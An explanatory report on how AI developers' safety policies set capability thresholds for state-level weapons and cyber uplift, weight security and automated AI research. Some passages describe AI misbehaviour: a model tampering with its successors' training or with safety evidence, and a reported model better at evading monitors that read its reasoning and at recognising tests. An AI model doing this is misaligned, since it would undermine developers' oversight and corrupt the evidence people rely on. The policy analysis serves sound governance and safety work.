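# When frontier AI becomes a national-security risk, and when automated AI research does: the thresholds and the evidence

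## What frontier AI is and how capability thresholds work

A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a developer or a law calls for stricter controls on an AI model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each publish a policy based on these thresholds, and several governments have started to require such policies. The two levels that stand out are the ability to give states and state-backed groups serious help in building weapons or attacking computer systems, and the ability to do AI research with little or no human input.

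### Frontier models, agents and use inside the company

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write prose, program computers and answer questions about biology, whereas older systems each did one job. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers therefore worry about theft as well as about what customers do with the model.

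An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and picks the next action. Language models were essentially chat interfaces when Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, but by the time it announced version 3.0 of that policy in 2026, they could browse the web, run code and act on their own over many steps (Anthropic, 2026). This change matters for safety because an agent can carry out part of a harmful plan that a chat model could only describe.

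AI companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can. This is partly because a model exists as soon as training ends, while testing it and building safeguards for the public take longer. The models are also useful to the company for programming, research and security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) forecasts that models will soon do most of the company's security work. Internal use also serves as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for a limited group of staff.

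A company's choices can also widen the gap between what it has and what it sells. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

A model can be dangerous even if its developer only uses it internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a danger particular to internal use: a model with wide access could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

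### The if-then method

Anthropic built its first policy on what it calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. The developer describes how a model's abilities could lead to a severe harm, then sets a threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need for this to happen. It tests its models against the threshold as they improve. If a model reaches it, the developer applies safeguards it chose in advance: limits on use, monitoring, security against theft, and checks on the model's behaviour. Anthropic hoped this would work as an "internal forcing function", because staff who want to launch a model must first finish its safeguards.

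OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if it can measure the ability and identify a plausible way for it to lead to such harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that existing tools could not cause it at that scale or cost, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

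The tests are meant to measure what a determined adversary could get out of a model, which is more than an ordinary user sees. OpenAI therefore tests versions that hardly ever refuse a request and gives them the best tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the same model's abilities. Cheap automated tests come first, and if their results are high or unclear, the company can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or reviews by outside experts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a safety margin by setting alert thresholds, which a model should trigger before it reaches the real threshold, in case it gets there between full assessments. People still make the final decisions. OpenAI describes its determinations as holistic judgments on all the evidence, and Google DeepMind concedes that its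 own involve "some level of subjective analysis".

A threshold on training compute avoids much of that judgment. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and a developer can count it before the model exists. Better methods get more out of the same hardware, so developers also use effective compute, which multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the methods. If both triple, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic has used this measure to decide when to test. Version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, called for a new full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training.

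But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning were unlocking new abilities with less training than before, and a count of training compute would miss part of such a gain. A capability threshold is based on the ability itself, so someone has to measure that ability, and others can dispute the measurement.

Policies also differ in which activities they control. Release controls govern what outsiders can do with a model, while development controls govern whether, and under what conditions, the company may keep training the model or use it internally.

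| Developer | Threshold | Before outside release | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Security controls during development; for cyberattack ability, also checks on the model's behaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | Critical | The same | Safeguards during development; no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
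| Google DeepMind | Critical level for misuse | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Adequate security for the model weights |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level for AI research | The same | Adequate security for the model weights; safeguards for high-risk internal use, though not for further development |

The last row covers activity inside the company because a model can speed up AI research without being released to customers. OpenAI's Critical level extends furthest into internal work, and for more than two years it was hypothetical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*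 confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first, on 1 September. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorted the company's controls into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### Company policies since 2023

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before, and left the higher levels largely undefined. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google published its first version on 17 May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted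 similar policies by March 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews companies' risk assessments, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in only eight.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split that threshold in two and added another for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. OpenAI's April 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a separate category; it had been part of a broader one called model autonomy. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025 and again in April 2026, when it added a lower tier of thresholds for significant risks that fall short of its critical levels.

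In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after the Astra finding, it announced that it would also revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. Anthropic had completely rewritten its own policy by then.

### Why Anthropic split its policy in two

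Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise about its own conduct. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Many readers took this to mean that the company would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time.

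Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic gave three reasons, which it said compounded one another. First, its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they end. Second, governments had moved slowly, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for the higher levels seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research institute, ranks the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attackers that a developer can keep out, and its researchers had judged SL5 "currently not possible".

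The central argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one of them stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. A promise to stop regardless of what others do could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

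Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first contains measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do: maintaining its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and working towards public but non-binding safety goals. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security at roughly SL4 for the more dangerous abilities. A few of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If its rivals have all made such a case, it will also delay if necessary to match them.

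Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it. They think the collective-action problem is real. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise would also have given Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since it would then have had to pause. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting. Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and grades itself on them. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had so far.

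That last objection challenges the central argument, which explains why one company's promise is not enough but does not by itself show that the promise was worthless. Anthropic's rivals had already given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI allows itself to relax a safeguard if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind takes into account the safeguards on other companies' models when it judges its own.

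The argument also applies more strongly to development than to release. A company that holds back a product loses revenue, but it can still use its newest model for its own research, so it need not fall behind. Anthropic announced a pause of this kind in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now wanted the industry to slow down. He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors, each better at this work than the last.

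### The two levels in question

Developers do not agree on which dangerous abilities to track. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement most closely. Google DeepMind also sets capability levels for nuclear and radiological weapons and for harmful manipulation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of its policy, and that the policy gives no reason. This report focuses on help to states and state-backed groups, and on automated AI research.

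It is just as hard to tell whether a model has reached either level. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that ruling out its threshold for AI research, then set at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, was becoming more difficult and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. In November Anthropic declared the new threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared this declaration, made in a share-sale filing of 10 November, with a document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR, an outside reviewer,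 agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

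## The argument for a threshold at help to states and state-backed groups

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than with the other means available to it. National-security uplift is uplift that lets a state or a state-backed group do harm on a scale that matters to a nation's security. A threshold at this level needs its own argument because the more familiar worry about AI and weapons concerns amateurs, who have a great deal to learn from a good model. Government weapons laboratories employ people who already know most of what an amateur would learn, so one could argue that developers should concentrate on amateurs and leave states to diplomats and intelligence agencies.

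The case for including states is that they are more likely than amateurs to try, start much closer to success and can do more damage. A modest improvement in a state's abilities could therefore add more risk than a large improvement in an amateur's. The strength of this argument depends on what each actor lacks and how it would obtain a model.

### Who would use a model, and how

A lone individual lacks both knowledge and practical skill. In 2025 Anthropic considered someone with a basic science education, some funding and up to a year, but no specialist training. It asked how much further that person would get with full access to a model, used as an always-available tutor, than with the online resources of 2023. A lone individual cannot train a frontier model and is unlikely to steal one, so they would have to use one as a customer and get past its refusals, or download one with published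 weights. Anthropic noted that users can probably remove the safeguards from published weights easily. It set a threshold at this level because the number of people able to cause mass harm could rise greatly, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

A well-funded team can buy equipment and hire trained scientists. In 2026 Anthropic gave the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top international universities. It lacks the judgment of the world's leading specialists. There may be only hundreds of them, and approaching one could alert the authorities. A model that could do a specialist's part of the work would remove that obstacle. The team would probably use the model as a customer and hide its purpose, because most teams could not steal the weights from a well-defended company. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that only about ten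 non-state groups had both the resources or backing of a state and the skill to invent new kinds of attack.

A moderately resourced state programme has laboratories, secrecy and legal protection at home, but it is short of first-rate scientists. Anthropic's test in 2025 was whether a model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. The programme could buy access to a model, but its questions would pass through a foreign company's servers, where monitoring might detect them. Most such states lack the computing power and expertise to build a frontier model themselves. Stealing one would let the programme run it in private, remove its refusals and keep using it for years.

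A leading state already has most of the knowledge it needs, but it is short of skilled labor. Even a large intelligence agency has a limited number of expert hackers, and a model that does part of their work lets them attack more targets at once. A leading state may build its own models or use those of its domestic companies, so a foreign developer's refusals and account bans hardly affect it. It might still steal a rival's weights to save time or close a gap. A developer's main protection against such a state is to secure its weights.

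### How the expected harm adds up

The differences between these actors combine in a simple formula:

*added expected harm = number of actors × chance that each tries × rise in the chance of success × harm from a success*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 amateurs have access to a model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, and the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0 to 1%. On average the amateurs make 0.1 attempts, and the model adds 0.001 expected successes. Suppose also that ten state programmes each have a 1 in 100 chance of trying, and the model raises their chance of success from 50% to 60%. They also make 0.1 attempts on average, but the model adds 0.01 expected successes, ten times as many. The whole difference arises because the model raises the chance of success by ten percentage points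 for the states and by one for the amateurs.

The formula holds the chance of trying and the harm constant, but a model could change both. Suppose the model also doubles each state's chance of trying, to 2 in 100, because the project now looks more worthwhile. Expected successes then rise from 0.05 to 0.12, an increase of 0.07. If the chance of trying stays the same but the weapon is twice as harmful, the added harm is also 0.07, counting a success with the older weapon as one unit. Either change, combined with the better chance of success, has seven times the effect of the better chance alone. That would justify emphasizing novel weapons in thresholds for skilled actors, because a team that can already make a known weapon gains little from further instructions for it, whereas a more harmful weapon makes every attempt more dangerous.

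Other assumptions raise the amateurs' share of the harm. A state may build a weapon and never use it, because its enemies can retaliate against its territory and leaders. If states used only one in ten of the weapons they built, and amateurs used all of theirs, the two groups in the original example would add equal harm. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, because such attacks are rare and governments keep their programmes secret. The arithmetic shows only that small uplift to a few capable actors could matter.

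### How developers word the thresholds

In 2026 Anthropic replaced its threshold for state programmes with one about scarce expertise. The table paraphrases both thresholds, along with OpenAI's High and Critical levels for weapons and cyberattack. A zero-day is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do |
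|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons, 2025 | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Substantially improve the programme's ability to develop weapons, for example through new designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers |
| Anthropic, weapons, 2026 | A well-resourced team | Take the place of a world-leading specialist in designing and deploying a novel chemical or biological weapon |
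| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice with basic technical training | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering process with suitable equipment and no human help |
| OpenAI, cyberattack, High | Any attacker | Remove what limits the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of practically useful flaws |
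| OpenAI, cyberattack, Critical | Any attacker, or nobody | Produce zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Anthropic's replacement is easier to test, because a developer can check whether a model performs tasks that normally require one of a few hundred specialists, but cannot recruit a moderately resourced state programme for an experiment. The new threshold also covers more actors, because the team need not belong to a state. It is narrower in that the model must supply expertise the team would otherwise have to recruit, from design to deployment, whereas in 2025 a substantial acceleration of existing work could be enough. A model that halved the time a state programme needed, while the state's own specialists still directed the work, could have met the 2025 threshold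 but would probably miss the current one. Anthropic also required that the weapon be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It revised the wording again in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

OpenAI does not name states in these definitions, though its "expert" could be a government scientist. It compares the Critical level in biology to a new agent in the class that American health authorities consider most dangerous, and estimates that such a weapon could kill millions. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons, where states matter most, in a separate category of abilities that need more research. It plans to consult the American government on these weapons, partly because classified information is difficult to handle.

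At the High level for cyberattack, OpenAI's concern is that automation could multiply familiar kinds of attack until defenders can no longer keep up. At the Critical level, it fears that a single actor could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, calls the High threshold vague and objects that AI could give human attackers a massive boost before it automates anything. This matters particularly for states, which have many human attackers. The critique also calls the Critical threshold extremely high, but less than a year and a half after publishing that threshold, OpenAI judged that Astra met it.

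Anthropic treated cyberattacks differently. In 2025 it listed sophisticated, destructive cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but did not set a threshold. One reason it gave for waiting was that similar abilities might help defenders. A model that finds a software flaw can help the software's owner fix it, whereas a design for a new biological weapon does not come with a vaccine that a government can make and distribute in time. The benefit to defenders still depends on who gets the model first and how quickly organisations install fixes, so it weakens the case for a threshold without removing it.

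Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the uplift formula. In September 2025 it set its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the point where a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Its critical level for cyberattack used the same harm test but did not specify the attacker's resources. The April 2026 framework keeps both critical levels and adds a lower, tracked level for weapons but not for cyberattack. The phrase "low to medium resources" could include a modest state programme, but it excludes the leading states.

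### How secure the weights have to be

Security is the relevant safeguard against a state that would rather steal a model than pay to use it. RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which sorts attackers by the money, people and time they can spend.

| Security level | Attacker that a developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
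| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | State agencies and other leading hacking organisations, in a standard operation | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
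| SL5 | The most capable states, in an operation of the highest priority | A thousand people for several years, up to $1 billion |

The same state can pose an SL4 or an SL5 threat, depending on how much it wants the weights. An intelligence agency that includes an AI company among many routine targets is an SL4 threat, but the threat rises to SL5 if the agency's government decides that the model is worth a national effort.

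Anthropic's 2026 policy points to roughly SL4 for novel weapons because the threshold concerns teams with substantial money and staff. Stopping these teams from using the model as customers achieves little if they, or a state backing them, can copy it. Anthropic argues that even such actors should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying a model. It says "roughly" because the right level depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible system of international or industry-wide rules. In its recommendations for automated AI research, it expects at least the same security and adds that developers bound by such rules would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

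However, SL4 is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic designed ASL-3, the protections it promises for its own models, mainly against non-state attackers. Google appears to recommend less than SL4. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported the new level in September, and Google's earlier frameworks took their security levels from RAND's scale. A company's model could therefore help state-backed teams while the company's security is designed for weaker thieves.

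Anthropic's 2025 standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many organisations with general methods, but it deliberately excluded states that target the company specifically. In May 2025 Anthropic also widened the exclusion for insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version excluded all insiders whom a state had compromised, and all employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

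The reason was the kind of harm that ASL-3 was meant to prevent. Under the amateur weapons threshold, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought that jailbreaks (ways around the model's refusals) were more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. Under its AI research threshold of the time, the danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft either. Anthropic also expected its tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase states' ability to do harm.

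This is consistent, since there is little point in protecting a model from someone who gains nothing by having it. But a thief can pass on the weights, and an insider who published them would give everyone an unguarded model at once, which is the situation the amateur threshold is about. The exclusion also stops making sense once a model does help states, because the attackers Anthropic left out are then the ones who matter most.

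### The balance of power and the risk of sabotage

AI could also destabilize relations between states without helping anyone carry out an attack. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers, in principle, work on energy, robotics and weapons as well as on AI, because rapid progress in these fields could disrupt the global balance of power. A state that fears falling permanently behind a rival may act before the rival gains its advantage.

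This fear is the basis of the strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers a state whose rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at almost all intellectual work. The rival may gain overwhelming military power if it keeps control of its system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control, so the state has a reason to stop the project either way. It could begin with spying, go on to covert interference with training, and in the extreme attack data centres physically. Each state therefore refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured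 destruction.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are less certain about where AI will lead. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), they consider both a sudden decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate, and slower shifts in economic and military power. They also warn about instability during the race to build AGI. If a government is convinced that the first state to build AGI will dominate the others, it may take dangerous steps even if AGI would not have brought that dominance.

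Critics have questioned whether sabotage would deter anyone. Three other RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to strike first, against a project that may be spread over many sites, and risk war. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres reveals little about an advance in methods, so a state might miss the moment to act or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states will have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that deterrence can work with imperfect information.

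Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the motive does not depend on anyone's approval. But it may not produce restraint, and Arnold's objection on this point is hard to answer. Deterrence requires a line that both sides can recognise, and the thresholds in company policies are poorly suited to this because companies apply them using private data and much personal judgment. Security that keeps a rival from stealing weights also makes it harder for that rival to watch or disrupt the project, which could leave the rival with only more violent options. This gives governments a reason to want notice of dangerous capabilities, but it does not establish which capability should count as the line.

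### The objection that states already have these abilities

States have built chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and have broken into well-defended networks, without help from AI. If a model adds nothing to what they can do, restricting it inconveniences legitimate users without making anyone safer.

In the invented example, the states' contribution falls below the amateurs' only if the model raises a state's chance of success by less than one percentage point. An increase that small is plausible for a leading state making a familiar weapon, because its chance of success may already be close to 100%. It is much less plausible for a moderately resourced programme. Libya worked towards nuclear weapons for decades and gave up in 2003 without having built one. A state with money and time may still lack the expertise that the 2026 Anthropic threshold is about.

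For cyberattacks, the objection doesn't account for how many targets a state can attack at once. An agency able to break into any one hospital network may not have the staff to break into five hundred in the same week. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be new allows for this because it includes scale and cost.

Choosing the baseline is harder. OpenAI compares what novices can do with a model to what they could do with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses a world with the AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from dismissing each model as only slightly better than the last while the total danger keeps growing. But it can make the uplift to a leading state look large even when that state has a comparable model of its own, in which case withholding one company's model would change little. The older baseline is right for judging how dangerous AI has become,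 but judging how much a single developer's safeguards can prevent requires a current one.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives another reason for calm, at least about models that a company runs on its own servers. Small-scale misuse will probably come first, and the company can withdraw the model once it notices. This is reassuring about amateurs and careless criminals, but less so about states, which are better able to hide what they do and have less need to practise in public. A state that has copied the weights can also keep using the model after the developer withdraws it.

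## The argument for a threshold at automated AI research

Automated AI research harms nobody directly, unlike a weapon or a cyberattack, and most of it is ordinary work that AI companies already pay people to do. Developers set a threshold for it because of what it could lead to. New abilities could appear faster than anyone can build safeguards for them, people could lose track of how the models are built, and one company or state could pull far ahead of the others.

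### Why faster research is a risk

Building and testing a safeguard takes time, and much of the work moves at human speed. OpenAI's example of the acceleration it fears is the step from its model o1 to its successor o3 taking just four weeks. At that pace, three to six generations of models could appear between one of Anthropic's Risk Reports and the next. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misbehaviour than any it has already analysed. At one generation every four weeks, the company could have replaced that model before the analysis was due.

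AI can also speed up safety research, and safeguards might keep up if it did so by the same factor. But some of the work, such as laboratory studies with human volunteers and decisions by boards and legislatures, takes as long as it did before. OpenAI's response is to start early, treating the lower of its two research thresholds as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the higher one.

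The same concern is one reason Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now. It expects that a speed-up in AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. AI research is also where models are probably strongest and progress is easiest to assess.

If AI models write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, people may lose sight of the process, and few may know why a new model turned out as it did. Anthropic expects that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, which would make tampering with the evidence a more serious danger. It plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published account of how its models should behave.

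This plan relies on AI to check AI, which helps only if the checking model is reliable and the model being checked cannot evade it. There is already some reason for concern. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model the company released after judging that it met the lower research threshold. In some tests, the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

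Finally, a lead in automated research could grow. Suppose that two companies are six months apart and progress at the leader becomes five times as fast, while its rival continues at the old rate. Six months later, the gap is two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The rival may narrow it by copying published ideas or automating its own research, but the lead could still last long enough to matter in weapons, energy or robotics. For the same reason, Google DeepMind worries that anyone who stole a model able to automate research, and had enough computing power, could soon reach abilities far beyond those in the company's other thresholds. Theft would mainly help states and large companies, because few others have the hardware.

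Anthropic also recommends restrictions to prevent abuse by the developer itself. These would stop even the company's chief executive and most privileged engineers from getting around the rules on internal use. Security against outsiders doesn't address this danger because these people already have access to the model.

### How the developers word their thresholds

| Threshold | What has to happen | Response |
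|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost | Anthropic's planned safeguards; for the industry, roughly SL4 security and a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely |
| Anthropic, pace | AI capabilities progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in substantial part because of automation | The same |
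| OpenAI, High | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
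| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates | Recommended security at SL3; controls on release and high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Recommended security at SL4 across the industry; the same controls on use |

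Anthropic's threshold is met if either of two conditions is met. The cost limit in the first condition excludes an AI workforce that can do the job but is far too expensive to use. The second condition could be met while people still direct all of the research. Conversely, models might replace the entire research staff without doubling progress if a shortage of computing power slowed the experiments.

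The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have predicted, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The comparison uses the fastest earlier period so that an ordinary return from a slow spell to a fast one does not count. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or hardware, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continued, would bring even greater acceleration. Plausibility is a low standard of proof, which suits a warning because a speed-up might be well advanced by the time a company could prove its cause.

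Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires a substantial acceleration that has already happened, but gives no number for "substantially". A model that could speed up research would not count until Google had used it to do so. The company's automation threshold covers such a model, but only if it can do an entire team's work. Google DeepMind uses information about its own research as well as tests, because it thinks no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. With weapons, however, an outsider might try harder than the testers to draw out a dangerous ability.

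It also recommends weaker security for acceleration than for full automation. It expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's tools and working practices, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit. A stolen model that can replace a whole team is more dangerous, so Google DeepMind accepts the high costs of SL4 for full automation.

OpenAI wrote its definitions in April 2025 and still used them in November 2026, when it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High level and GPT-6.2 Sol, assessed at the same time, did not. High describes how much a model helps each researcher, while Critical and the measures of pace describe overall progress. An assistant that helps each researcher a great deal may change overall progress much less.

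### The arithmetic of doubled progress

Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubled progress would then mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a single year, rather than 18-fold, because growth compounds from one year to the next.

If computing power still only triples, because AI does not build data centres any faster, methods must improve 27-fold in a year (81 ÷ 3 = 27). That is three ordinary years of improvement in one, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. So for overall progress to double, methods have to improve three times as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats every tripling as an equal step.

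To see what this requires of the researchers, one needs a rule for how labour and experiments combine. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple one from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function. With equal weights, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

*√(research labour) × √(computing power for experiments)*

Tripling both inputs triples the rate. If only labour changes, its square root has to triple, so labour must rise ninefold.

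The same calculation works for other speeds. If compute and methods contribute equally at first, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, then progress *s* times as fast requires methods to improve 2*s* − 1 times as fast, which takes (2*s* − 1)² times as much labour.

| Overall progress | Improvement in methods | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
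| 3 times | 5 times as fast | 25 times |
| 5 times | 9 times as fast | 81 times |

This allows a rough comparison of the developers' thresholds. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would need 81 times the labour, while Anthropic's doubling would need nine times. If an assistant at OpenAI's High level doubled each researcher's useful labour, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be only about 20% faster. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures from 2024 and counts generations of models instead of effective compute.

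Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its review of Anthropic, gives a range for the increase in labour. If methods already contribute more to progress than hardware does, they need a smaller relative speed-up to double the overall pace. For example, if methods were improving ninefold a year while compute tripled, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast, which would require only about six times the labour. Cotra also allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up at Anthropic and how much of it AI caused. She assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times the labour.

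A company needs more help from AI to sustain a faster rate of progress than to reach it, because the easiest improvements come first and each later one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more hardware every year. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, but hiring does not speed up to match, so the help from AI has to keep growing.

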